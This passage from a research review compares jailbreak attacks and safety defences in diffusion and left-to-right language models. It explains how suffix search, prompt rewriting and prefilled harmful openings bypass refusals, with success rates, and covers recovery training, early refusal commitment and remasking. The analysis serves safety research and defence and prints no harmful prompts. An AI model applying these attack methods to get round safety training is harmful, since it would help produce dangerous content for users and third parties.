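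The best-known automated attack adds a suffix, a short and often gibberish string of tokens, to a harmful request. A program searches for a suffix that raises a score, usually the probability of an answer that starts by complying. It uses gradients, which measure how much a small change in the input would change the score, to guess which token swaps would help. It then tests some of them, keeps the best and repeats. The standard version, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), needs access to the model's weights, although a finished suffix sometimes works on other models.

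A left-to-right model suits this search because it can compute the exact probability of any chosen answer in one pass. A masked diffusion model's training loss is an average over random masks, so the program has to estimate the answer's score from a sample of masks instead.

He et al., who proposed the stepwise-reduction bound, tested GCG on LLaDA-1.5, a version of LLaDA with extra preference training. The attack succeeded on 16% of the 100 harmful requests in the JailbreakBench benchmark. They compare this with a rate of about 50% for Llama-3 8B, reported in *AttnGCG* (2024). *AttnGCG* used requests from a different benchmark and counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success. When GPT-4 judged the responses instead, the rate was 42%.

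LLaDA-1.5 complied with 10% of plain requests (those with no suffix) according to a language-model judge, and a search for refusal phrases found none in 19% of its responses. If the 16% success rate with suffixes comes from the judge, the suffixes added six successes in 100, which could easily be chance. If it comes from the phrase search, the success rate was slightly lower with suffixes than without them. For Llama-2 7B, by contrast, *AttnGCG* reports 0% for plain requests and 48% with suffixes. The suffixes therefore seem to have had little effect on LLaDA-1.5, but the model also complied fairly often without them.

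It's harder to say that diffusion caused the resistance. He and colleagues made LLaDA-1.5 generate its response strictly left to right, to match the conditions GCG was designed for. This removed the flexible order that normally distinguishes a diffusion model, although the model could still attend in both directions. They didn't run the attack on a matched left-to-right model, so the gap between 16% and 50% could come from differences in safety training, requests or judges.

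### Rewritten requests

Two other attacks, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, use a language model to rewrite a harmful request and need no access to the target model's weights. He et al. tried both on three diffusion models. The table gives the success rates, as judged by a language model. HarmBench is a larger benchmark of 400 requests.

| Requests | Model | Plain request | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
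| JailbreakBench | LLaDA | 15% | 18% | 12% |
| | LLaDA-1.5 | 10% | 16% | 16% |
| | Dream | 0% | 8% | 5% |
| HarmBench | LLaDA | 22% | 33% | 8% |
| | LLaDA-1.5 | 20% | 35% | 11% |
| | Dream | 1% | 2% | 1% |

PAIR raised the compliance rate in all six rows, by 1 to 15 percentage points. AutoDAN-Turbo lowered it in three of them. On HarmBench, LLaDA complied with 22% of plain requests but 8% of AutoDAN-Turbo's versions of them.

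The phrase search found no refusal phrase in 29% of LLaDA's responses to plain JailbreakBench requests and in 66% of its responses under either attack. The rewritten prompts stopped the model from refusing in its usual words more often, but the judge rarely found the resulting responses harmful. LLaDA may have misunderstood the longer prompts, the rewriting may have changed the request, or the 128-token limit may have cut the answers short. Any of these would lower the attacks' success rate without making the model safer.

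He and colleagues also found lower success rates on the diffusion models than on GPT-4o, a left-to-right model. GPT-4o isn't a suitable control because it is much more capable, which may make it better at following an elaborate harmful prompt. Dream's rates were far below LLaDA's, even for plain requests. Both are masked diffusion models, so much of the variation must come from something other than the way they generate text.

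ReNeLLM, another attack that predates these diffusion models, did succeed on 63% of JailbreakBench requests with LLaDA and 64% with LLaDA-1.5, but on only 11% with Dream. Without one of its two components, its success rates on the two LLaDA models fell to 9% and 10%. Prompts better suited to diffusion models succeeded on 33% of requests with Dream, 86% with LLaDA and 87% with LLaDA-1.5, where the stepwise reduction disappeared.

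### Does a response become safer as the model denoises it?

He and colleagues explain the failed attacks by stepwise reduction, the assumption that each denoising step brings the response closer to safety. To measure this, they sampled N responses at each step and checked each one for phrases from a list of refusal expressions. Their estimate of the distance to safety at step t is

$$\hat D_t=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\text{safe}\big(x_t^{(j)}\big),$$

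where safe(x) is 1 if the response contains a listed phrase and 0 if it doesn't. If 30 of 100 samples contain one, the distance is 0.7. Averaged over 100 requests with GCG suffixes, the distance on LLaDA-1.5 fell during denoising.

This measure doesn't separate safe text from harmful text well. The list includes "illegal" and "Hello!", so harmful instructions with a warning that they are illegal count as safe. Gibberish counts as unsafe because it contains no refusal, which could by itself make the curve fall. On the first pass, the model predicts each position independently of what it will put in the others, so a sampled response may be too jumbled to contain a complete refusal phrase. As the text becomes readable, the phrases appear and the distance falls, even if the model was always going to refuse. Measuring the distance for plain requests that the model refuses would show how much of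 the fall comes from this effect.

He and colleagues also estimated the factor by which each step shrinks the distance, by dividing each distance by the one before it. They then multiplied the factors together. But in that product, all the intermediate distances cancel:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\hat D_{t-1}}{\hat D_t}=\frac{\hat D_0}{\hat D_T}.$$

Only the first and last distances remain in the product (steps count down, so the last distance is D̂₀). The product was well below 1 for GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, and close to 1 for the attacks that succeeded. This mostly restates which attacks succeeded, because an attack that leaves few refusals in the finished responses must have a high final distance.

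The reduction also seems weak. With PAIR, 63% of LLaDA-1.5's finished responses on JailbreakBench contained no refusal phrase. If the sampled responses were similar, the distance fell from at most 1 to about 0.63 over the 32 denoising steps, so each step multiplied it by at least 0.986 on average.

Their additional results contradict the explanation more directly. With ReNeLLM, the distance stayed high throughout denoising on LLaDA-1.5, and they attribute the attack's success to this. On the original LLaDA, they report that the distance fell steadily under the same attack, yet the attack succeeded almost equally often on the two models (63% and 64%). A falling distance therefore doesn't show that an attack will fail.

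They also give an example in which words such as "Sure" appear early and a refusal later replaces them. These words must have been provisional predictions, because committed tokens have a lasting effect. In *DiffuGuard*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) found that the safety of the first tokens LLaDA commits strongly influences the finished response. *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models* connects a similar weakness to optimised attacks.

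Li and colleagues also found that when harmful requests were disguised, LLaDA's deeper layers gave high probabilities to both refusal words such as "sorry" and compliant words such as "Here", in different positions within the same step. The standard sampler's preference for confident predictions favoured compliance. Choosing positions at random instead lowered the attack success rate by about 10 percentage points on a set of such requests, but made the text less fluent. These results suggest that LLaDA's safety depends heavily on which words the sampler commits first.

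### Noisy gradients

Yadav and colleagues searched for suffixes that made the target answer harder for their two matched pairs of models to predict. They measured accuracy on TriviaQA questions instead of harmful compliance. The search ran for 50 optimisation steps on 50 samples, with suffixes of four or eight tokens. The table gives each model's largest drop in accuracy and its accuracy on 200 clean questions from the main experiment.

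| Model | Clean accuracy | Largest drop with a suffix | Average gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 0.185 | −0.02 (a gain) | 2,100 |
| LLaMA-3 | 0.545 | 0.44 | 427 |
| Dream | 0.220 | 0.05 | 1,472 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.400 | 0.25 | 1,627 |

The left-to-right models lost far more accuracy, but they also started with higher accuracy. The researchers looked for the shortest suffix that lowered accuracy by at least 20%. If that means 20 percentage points, LLaDA's clean accuracy is too low for it to ever reach the threshold, and Dream would have to get nearly every question wrong. Dream lost about 23% of its clean accuracy, compared with 63% for Qwen2.5 and 81% for LLaMA-3. With 50 questions, any drop should be a multiple of 0.02, but 0.05 and 0.25 aren't, so the second pair may have been tested on a different number of questions.

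The diffusion models' gradients were large enough to guide the search, but Yadav and colleagues argue that the gradients kept changing direction. To save memory, they estimated each gradient from one random mask at one noise level. A different mask hides different parts of the answer and can favour a different token swap. In their plots, the loss rose steadily for the left-to-right models, as the search intended, but went up and down erratically for the diffusion models.

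Some of that erratic movement in the loss would appear even if the suffix never changed, because the masking ratio was random and the loss adds up the errors at the masked positions. For a ten-token answer, it covers about one token at a masking ratio of 0.1 and nine tokens at 0.9.

A noisy search can miss a real weakness. Suppose one token swap is clearly harmful when averaged over all masks, but the random error in a single-mask estimate is ten times as large as the effect. Choosing swaps from such estimates is close to guessing. Averaging over n independent masks divides the error by √n, so the error would be the same size as the effect with 100 masks and half the size of the effect with 400, though the model would be equally vulnerable in each case.

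This problem is well known in research on image classifiers, where it is called obfuscated gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences in 2018 and found that seven relied on making gradients uninformative. Better attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. One way to attack defences that use randomness was to average the gradients over many random draws.

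The randomness comes from how the attacker estimates the training loss. LLaDA doesn't use random masking ratios when it answers a question, so this randomness isn't part of its defence. Yadav and colleagues list greedy settings as their default, which normally give the same answer every time for the same prompt. A harmful suffix would then work reliably, however hard it was to find.

An attack averaged over many masks would help show whether the earlier resistance came from a weak search or from the suffixes having little effect on the model. If the attack succeeded, the search was too weak. If it still failed after a long search with accurate scores for each candidate, there would be much better evidence that the suffixes have little effect. The original search also ran for only 50 steps, compared with 500 in *AttnGCG*. In their results section, Yadav and colleagues limit their claim to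 short suffixes, but their conclusion describes resistance to gradient-based attacks as a universal trait of the architecture, which they can't establish with two models and one small search.

The closest experiment so far suggests that averaging may not be enough. In *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM*, Neyroud and Corley (2026) attacked the base version of LLaDA using an averaged loss, for which 128 masks are recommended. Their suffixes mostly failed on a sample of 50 harmful requests. A variant of the attack that altered the request itself did better. The loss was again erratic, going from 24.6 to 117.5 to 27.2 between similar versions of one request. Among ten versions, the only one that worked had the third-worst loss.

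If random masks had caused those jumps, using fewer masks should have made them larger, but Neyroud and Corley found no such increase. The loss may therefore be a poor predictor of what LLaDA writes. It is averaged over random masks, most of which may rarely occur during sampling because the sampler fills positions in order of confidence. In that case, averaging over more masks would make the loss estimate more precise without making it better at predicting the output. Their experiment was small, though, and the base model had no instruction tuning.

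### The energy-landscape account

A paper from September 2026 tries to explain why some attacks succeed. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, describe denoising as movement across a landscape with a safe region and a harmful region. Safety training raises a barrier between them. They measure which side a partly finished response is on with

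$$\Delta E=\log\frac{P(\text{the final response is safe})}{P(\text{the final response is harmful})}.$$

If a response has a 95% chance of ending up safe, ΔE is log 19, or about 2.9. ΔE is zero at even odds and negative when the response is more likely to end up harmful. Calculating it exactly would require summing the probabilities of too many possible responses, so the researchers instead compare the total probability of 36 refusal tokens (such as "sorry") with that of 32 compliance tokens (such as "sure") at each masked position.

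On the first pass, before the model had committed any tokens, the ratio of refusal to compliance was already 5 to 11 times as high for harmful requests as for harmless ones. A harmful request had an 86% to 96% chance of scoring higher than a harmless one, depending on the model and the comparison. With plain harmful requests, the average response stayed on the safe side throughout denoising. The tendency to refuse was therefore present from the start, so repeated denoising steps probably don't create it.

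On this account, a successful attack must either hide the harmful nature of the request at the start or push the response over the barrier later. Crossing the barrier has a minimum cost in what Bach and colleagues call kinetic energy, which measures how fast the model's predictions change. If the gap goes from +δ to −δ over a time τ, its average rate of change is 2δ/τ in size. Energy depends on the square of this rate, added up over the time taken, which gives

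$$\left(\frac{2\delta}{\tau}\right)^2\tau=\frac{4\delta^2}{\tau}.$$

The full bound divides this by the number of masked positions and by a term for how sensitive the gap is to changes in the predictions. Doubling the barrier's height quadruples the minimum energy, and crossing it faster takes more energy. However, fast change doesn't prove that a response is harmful, because a difficult but harmless answer can also involve a lot of it.

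Bach and colleagues turned the theory into a detector that combines the first-pass ratio with two measures of how quickly predictions change. On LLaDA and Dream, an attack had an 83% to 96% chance of scoring higher than a harmless request. When the researchers weakened known attacks until the detector missed them, the attacks also stopped producing harmful content. They didn't test attackers who optimise against the detector. The word lists depend on language, so the first-pass ratio worked less well on Chinese prompts until the researchers built new lists.

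The attacks in these experiments were made for diffusion models, so the results don't directly explain why attacks written for left-to-right models, such as GCG suffixes, fail. They do suggest comparing the first-pass ratio with and without a GCG suffix. If the suffix fails because it leaves the model's initial tendency to refuse intact, the ratio should be about the same. If the ratio drops and the model still refuses, something later in denoising must be blocking the attack.

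### Weaknesses that both kinds of model share

Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries*, found that Dream, a diffusion model, inherits safety flaws from the weights of Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model. A change to the network's internals that they worked out on Qwen2.5 alone raised the attack success rate on Dream from 1.9% to 73.2%. Making such a change requires control of the model's weights, so this doesn't show that prompts transfer as easily. But because the weakness carried over, it is harder to credit diffusion for Dream's usual refusals.

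Prompts can also transfer from diffusion models to left-to-right ones. Dumitrescu and colleagues report success rates of up to 77.1% on Llama-3 8B and 86.9% on Qwen2.5 7B for prompts optimised with a diffusion model. In Yadav and colleagues' much smaller search, suffixes optimised on the diffusion models lowered the left-to-right models' accuracy by 0.12 to 0.15 but hardly affected the models they were optimised on. Testing random suffixes of the same length would show whether the search found a shared weakness or whether left-to-right models are just more sensitive to gibberish.

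### Detecting harm in long prompts

Many systems use a separate guard model to check prompts and responses for harmful content. An attacker might hide a harmful phrase early in a long, mostly harmless prompt. *Safety Reconstructed* tests this with LLaDA-Guard, the diffusion-based classifier whose calibration the previous section described. The paper varies the position of a harmful cue in a prompt and the amount of harmless filler. LLaDA-Guard's performance stayed close to its best wherever the cue appeared, while several left-to-right guards did much worse when the cue came early in a long prompt.

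This is one of the few tests in which the position of the problem text varies, and it favours the diffusion model. But LLaDA-Guard also makes its decision in a different way. Most guards read the text and predict a single verdict, "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard masks parts of the text and measures how well it can fill them in under each label:

$$s=\log p(\text{text}\mid\text{unsafe})-\log p(\text{text}\mid\text{safe}).$$

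A positive score means that the "unsafe" label explains the text better. A score of 2 corresponds to an 88% probability that the text is unsafe, if both labels were equally likely to begin with. Masked tokens from anywhere in the text contribute to the score, so it is less likely to depend mainly on one striking phrase or on the last few words.

This seems to reduce false alarms too. On harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito, LLaDA-Guard was right 87.9% of the time. Two strong left-to-right guards, WildGuard and the largest Qwen3Guard, scored 77.0% and 80.2%, but Llama Guard 3 did better than LLaDA-Guard, at 94.8%. Across six benchmarks with both safe and unsafe text, LLaDA-Guard had the highest average F1, a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, at 84.9, but WildGuard was close behind at 84.8. Qwen3Guard was slightly better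 at ranking texts by how likely they were to be unsafe.

A left-to-right model could use the same scoring method, because it can calculate the probability of a text given a "safe" or "unsafe" label. Training one on the same examples and repeating the position test would show how much of LLaDA-Guard's advantage comes from two-sided attention and how much from the scoring method.

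## Does either kind of model recover when its response has been started for it?

The most direct safety test of a corrupted beginning is to start a harmful answer for the model and see whether it continues or refuses. Neither a left-to-right model nor a standard masked diffusion sampler can delete this opening, so recovery means refusing while the harmful text stays in place.

### Why safety training stops after the opening

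Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a left-to-right model's response, and called this shallow safety alignment. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the 330 harmful requests in their benchmark. Such an opening can prevent most harmful answers even in a model without safety training. The base version of the model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its response with an apology and a refusal.

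Training can stop there because a harmful answer is unlikely as soon as its first token is unlikely. If x is the request, h a harmful answer and h₁ its first token, then

$$p(h\mid x)=p(h_1\mid x)\;p(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1).$$

Suppose both factors are 0.9 before safety training, so the harmful answer has a probability of 0.81. If training cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, that probability falls to 0.0009. But if someone supplies h₁, the model still completes the harmful answer with a probability of 0.9.

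To find out how deep the training went, Qi and colleagues compared the chat model with its base version at each position k of a harmful answer:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,h_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,h_{<k})\big).$$

Their next-token predictions diverged widely for the first few tokens and much less after that. Supplying the first five tokens of its response raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful compliance from near zero to 42.1%, and supplying 40 raised it to 57.0%.

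Qi and colleagues blame the training data. People rarely write examples in which an assistant starts to comply and then refuses. Reinforcement learning rarely produces them either, because a model that already opens with a refusal almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add an explanation based on training in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. A left-to-right model tends to continue whatever it has begun, which they call autoregressive consistency. The base model gives "I cannot" a low probability as the start of a reply to a request, but once those words are there, it already gives the rest of the refusal a high probability. In ordinary training, the push on the correct token's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A token with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of 0.99, while one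 at 0.99 gets only 0.01. Most of the learning therefore happens on the refusal's opening words.

Their theorem assumes that every later token has a probability above 1 − ε for some small ε. It bounds the matrix A of derivatives that describes how the next-token probabilities respond to changes in the model's scores:

$$\|A\|_F^2<2\varepsilon.$$

The left side is at most 1/4 for any distribution, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/8, that is, when the token probability is above 0.875. Lyu and colleagues measured probabilities of around 0.5 for later tokens in two Llama models, and at that level the push is still half its maximum. They present those measurements as support for a weaker version of the assumption. The theory explains why the model learns less from late tokens, but it doesn't show that the model learns almost nothing from them.

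Other evidence points to a general tendency to continue text. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a base model without safety training showed the same collapse when its response had been started for it. The safety-trained model still represented the request as harmful exactly as strongly as it did requests it refused.

### Restoring refusal in left-to-right models

If the cause is missing training examples, adding them should help. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time the model learned to refuse immediately, and otherwise to refuse after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. When 40 tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, the rate of harmful compliance fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's win rate against an older model, a measure of general usefulness, fell slightly, from 51.8%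 to 49.5%.

However, models recover best from the kind of corruption they trained on. Lyu and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat three kinds of further training, then tested it with harmful text either at the start of the response or partway through a refusal. The harmful text used in training was 50 tokens long. The table shows attack success rates.

| Further training | At the start, 25 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens | Inside a refusal, 25 tokens | Inside a refusal, 100 tokens |
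|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Refusals after harmful text at varied positions | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

The first row shows that a refusal already in progress gives almost no protection. The second shows that learning to recover from a harmful opening only partly helps a model recover from harmful text later in the response.

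Models also recover less often when the supplied opening is longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) started responses with up to 2,500 tokens of harmful text and checked whether a refusal phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens. With 25 tokens supplied, refusal rates on one benchmark fell from about 100% to below 10% for several models. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model with deeper safety training, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

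Zhang and colleagues also found a way to bring refusal back without retraining. Chat software puts a marker before each of the assistant's turns, and safety training has taught the model to refuse right after it. When the researchers inserted the marker again partway through a harmful response, the model often refused, because the marker returned it to the one place where its shallow training applies. In practice, the software inserts the marker into a separate copy of the conversation at regular intervals and stops the original response if the model refuses in the copy.

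A simple classifier also detected whether the response was harmful from the model's internal state at the inserted marker. It was more than 99.5% accurate on validation data, and it did better using the state at the marker than the state at the last word the model had written. The table shows the range of results across four benchmarks for Gemma 2 9B after a 500-token harmful opening.

| Method | Responses refused or stopped |
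|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% |
| Recovery training as in Qi and colleagues | 47–61% |
| Turn marker inserted again | 79–94% |
| Classifier at the inserted marker | 99.7–100% |

The last row measures detection, because the software stops the response and the model doesn't have to write a refusal. Some harmful text may also reach the user before the next check. The signal is still useful here because stopping a response is easier than correcting one. Yuan and colleagues tried to fix reasoning errors with a similar internal signal, and their attempts failed.

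The classifier also stayed effective through more fine-tuning than recovery training did. With a 100-token opening, the recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate fell from 90% to 10% after 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions. The classifier still caught more than 99% of cases after 1,000 steps.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* raised the refusal rate to 74% by putting the model's own internal state from a refusal back into the network. A random change of the same size had no effect. The gap between recognising harm and refusing persists in newer models. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) studied six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 reasoning models and found that harmfulness was readable throughout their reasoning, but the computation that produces a refusal was concentrated at the start of the answer.

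Some newer training methods affect later parts of the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as much as standard preference training at positions 20 to 100. The method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) cut the average success rate of harmful openings across five models from 49.6% to 21.7% without training on such openings. But Llama 3 8B still complied at least 83.5% of the time, and the paper concludes that some models may need explicit training on responses that have been started for them.

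### One harmful token in a diffusion draft

A masked diffusion model can have harmful tokens anywhere in its draft. In *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, Yamabe and Sakuma measured how many of these tokens it takes to change the outcome. They had LLaDA write 128-token responses in 128 steps, so about one token became visible per step. They gave it drafts whose visible tokens all came from a harmful answer and let it finish them. GPT-4o judged the results on 100 harmful requests.

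According to the paper's text, a single visible token from the harmful answer at the first step raises the compliance rate from 2% to 21%, though the average over three runs is 17.3%. The token can come from anywhere in the answer, so it may often be an ordinary word. The paper's masking rule also leaves one token visible only on average. If the rule applies independently at each position, about 37% of drafts would contain no token from the harmful answer, and the compliance rate for the rest would be about 26%.

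Yamabe and Sakuma call this the priming vulnerability. They attribute it to safety training that teaches the model to produce a refusal from a fully masked response, but never from a draft that already contains part of a harmful answer. LLaDA's random masking gives the model practice with partly filled responses, but when the correct response is a refusal, all the visible tokens come from that refusal. Like left-to-right models, it therefore lacks practice with drafts that have already started to go wrong.

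Attacks that change only the prompt can exploit the same weakness. When Yamabe and Sakuma optimised suffixes against LLaDA's first-step predictions, 58.0% of attacks succeeded, compared with 20.0% when they estimated the target from random masks. At least some of the resistance to optimised suffixes described in the previous section therefore came from a weak search.

### Training diffusion models on contaminated drafts

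Yamabe and Sakuma's remedy, Recovery Alignment, trains the model on partly masked harmful answers, which ordinary safety training leaves out. The model fills in the masked tokens, a separate reward model scores the result for safety and usefulness, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring completions more likely. The number of harmful tokens left visible rises during training, because the model had difficulty learning when it started with hard cases.

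To isolate the effect of the contaminated drafts, they trained another copy of LLaDA the same way, but only from blank responses. The table shows attack success rates by the denoising step at which the harmful tokens appeared. With 128 steps, the step number roughly equals the number of harmful tokens.

| Model | No harmful tokens | Step 1 | Step 4 | Step 8 | Step 16 | Step 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
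| LLaDA as released | 2.0% | 17.3% | 44.0% | 68.7% | 88.7% | 96.7% |
| Trained from blank responses | 1.7% | 7.3% | 22.0% | 49.0% | 76.7% | 92.3% |
| Recovery Alignment | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 8.3% | 50.7% |

Extra safety training that started from blank responses helped a little when the response contained one or a few harmful tokens, but hardly at all by step 16. Training on contaminated drafts helped a lot until about a quarter of the response was fixed in place. The sampler can't remove those tokens, so even a well-trained model has to write its refusal around 32 tokens of a harmful answer.

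The average score on eleven ability benchmarks rose slightly, from 52.2% to 52.6%, but some individual scores rose and others fell. Accuracy on HumanEval fell from 22.0% to 17.1%, a drop of about eight problems out of 164. PIQA fell from 74.4% to 71.6%, while TruthfulQA rose from 47.6% to 53.4%. These benchmarks don't measure whether the model had started refusing harmless requests.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) use a simpler training signal in *A2D*. They mask random parts of harmful answers and train the model to predict the end-of-text token at every masked position. For harmless answers and refusals, the model learns to restore the original words. Random masking produces drafts at every stage of completion, with harmful text in any position, so the method needs no separate procedure for creating contaminated drafts.

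With a harmful opening supplied on HarmBench, training on deliberately contaminated drafts reduced attack success rates from 69.6% to 1.9% for LLaDA and from 64.0% to 0.0% for Dream. Fine-tuning LLaDA on ordinary refusals reduced its rate only to 65.8%. Training it to prefer safe answers over harmful ones reduced the rate to 9.0%, so contaminated drafts aren't the only remedy. However, preference training left the rate at 57.3% for the closely related LLaDA-1.5.

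The side effects again depend on the measure. LLaDA's average general-knowledge score fell from 66.6% to 66.2%, and its coding score rose from 32.6% to 35.0%. It still complied with all the short requests that sound dangerous but are harmless. On 70 longer requests of this kind, its compliance fell from 55.7% to 47.1%, though LLaDA-1.5's rose.

### Early in the text or early in denoising?

Jeung and colleagues also repeated Qi and colleagues' divergence measurement on LLaDA, filling in harmful answers from left to right, in order of confidence and at random. In all three orders, the divergence between the safety-trained and base models was high in the earliest steps and then fell quickly. Diffusion models therefore have shallow alignment too, but its depth is measured partly in denoising steps.

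Wang, Shi and colleagues (*Beyond Token Positions*, 2026) tried to separate the effect of the denoising step from that of position. They put a short agreeing phrase into the blank response before denoising began and varied only its position. The table shows attack success rates for 128-token responses.

| Model | No phrase | Phrase at 1% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 1.3% | 93.9% | 71.9% | 51.1% | 38.3% | 29.7% |
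| Dream | 1.9% | 74.1% | 31.6% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 5.1% |

The phrase was most effective at the beginning, but LLaDA often complied even when it came three quarters of the way through the response. In one example, the response opened with a refusal and turned harmful after the phrase. The effect may weaken at later positions partly because there is less room for a harmful answer, with only about 30 tokens left after a phrase at 75%. Dream's steeper decline would fit its origins as a left-to-right model, though the experiment doesn't test that.

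Conversely, a refusal phrase at the start of the response reduced the share of harmful answers by LLaDA's base version from 86.3% to 7.7%. Qi and colleagues had found a similar effect in left-to-right base models. In LLaDA, the phrase still reduced the share to 41.9% when it appeared 75% of the way through.

These results seem to conflict with Xie, Song and Luo (2025), who argue in *Where to Start Alignment?* that the middle tokens of a diffusion model's response matter more for safety than the first ones. They found that diffusion models tend to write roughly in reading order, which makes the middle hard for an attacker to influence, so they propose training the model to put refusals there. In Yamabe and Sakuma's tests, this training reduced the success rate of attacks that inserted harmful tokens at step 1 from 17.3% to 6.0%, but attacks at step 16 still succeeded 79.7% of the time. An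 attacker who can write directly into the draft can change the middle before the model reaches it.

Wang and colleagues also found that in 98% of LLaDA's harmful responses, a refusal word was the top prediction for some leading position at some step, almost as often as in its safe ones. But the sampler committed a refusal word in only 4.1% of the harmful responses, compared with 98% of the safe ones. The tendency to refuse lasted an average of 7 consecutive steps in harmful responses and 21 in safe ones.

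They used this finding to build a training-free defence, a sampler called Refusal-Aware Early Commitment (RAEC). During the early steps, it separately adds up the probabilities of refusal words and of agreeing words at each leading position. If the refusal total stays above both a threshold and the agreeing total for three steps in a row, the sampler immediately commits the most likely refusal word. Committed tokens are permanent, so later steps cannot replace that word.

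LLaDA's gains were modest. Its attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 28.8% to 23.3%, while Dream's fell from 10.0% to 5.3%. Under DIJA, an attack that supplies parts of the response in advance, LLaDA's rate fell from 40.5% to 34.0% and Dream's from 26.5% to 12.8%. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, LLaDA's rate rose from 1.3% to 1.6%. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by about 0.2 points for both models.

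The DIJA results are hard to compare with other work. On JailbreakBench, Wang and colleagues report that the attack succeeds 8.0% of the time against LLaDA without any defence, while Yamabe and Sakuma report 92.0% for the same setup. The two studies used different judges, but that seems unlikely to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues may have tested RAEC against a much weaker version of the attack.

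### Remasking as a defence

A diffusion model could also remove harmful text after writing it, which left-to-right models cannot do. DiffuGuard, the defence by Li and colleagues, does this for the first block of a response. It compares the network's average internal state for the original request with its state for the full input, including anything an attacker has added. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the sampler remasks a random share of the block's tokens and regenerates them, forbidding the previous token at each position. A second component adds randomness to the choice of which tokens to commit, mostly in the early steps.

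In the published headline result, DiffuGuard combined with a safety reminder in the prompt reduced the average attack success rate from 47.9% to 14.7% across four diffusion models and six kinds of attack. DiffuGuard alone reduced it to 27.8%.

The two attacks that supply parts of the response succeeded 96.8% of the time on average without a defence, about 47% with DiffuGuard alone and 27.9% with the reminder as well. Remasking provides nearly all of DiffuGuard's benefit against these attacks. When the researchers removed it and kept only the added randomness, DIJA succeeded against LLaDA 98.1% of the time, compared with 51.9% under the full defence. The randomness causes most of the loss in accuracy. LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.7% to 71.7% with both components, but only to 74.5% with remasking alone.

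The defence probably leaves the attacker's text in place and rewrites only the model's continuation, because it remasks only tokens outside the prompt, and Li and colleagues treat an attacker's template as part of the prompt. The check also needs a copy of the request without the attacker's additions, which a real system may not have.

*Remask, Don't Replace* describes a newer sampler that can turn any doubtful committed token back into a mask, except in the prompt. It could therefore remove a harmful opening only if the software counts that opening as part of the response.

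### The two kinds of model compared

The table sets out the results for each kind of model.

| | Left-to-right models | Masked diffusion models |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied text that stays fixed | all of it | all of it with the standard sampler, in any position |
| What ordinary safety training covers | refusing from the first token | refusing from a blank or partly written refusal |
| Where harmful text does damage | at the start, and also inside a refusal | most at the start and in early steps, but also later in the text |
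| Effect of recovery training on attack success | 57.0% to 4.5% (Llama-2, 40-token opening) | 88.7% to 8.3% (LLaDA, about 16 scattered tokens) |
| Restoring refusal without retraining | insert the turn marker again, or read the internal state there | commit refusal words early, or remask and regenerate |

None of these studies reports results for both kinds of model under the same protocol in its main experiments, so comparing their numbers directly would be misleading. About four harmful tokens produced 44.0% compliance in LLaDA, and five produced 42.1% in Llama-2, but LLaDA's tokens were scattered and Llama-2's were consecutive. The requests, judges and safety training also differed. He and colleagues claim that diffusion models are safer than left-to-right ones, but their evidence comes from attacks that change only the prompt, so it doesn't show which kind recovers better when its response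 has been started for it.

Dream and Qwen2.5 would be a reasonable pair for a direct test. Both would need the same requests, supplied openings, response length and judge. They would also need the same recovery training, because recovery training changes the result far more than any difference measured so far between the architectures.

The studies of started responses also leave out uniform diffusion. An experiment could run DiffusionGemma from left to right, as a diffusion model with the opening in the fixed context, and as a diffusion model with the opening on the canvas, where the model can replace it. Comparing the results would show whether being able to replace a harmful opening leads a model to do so.
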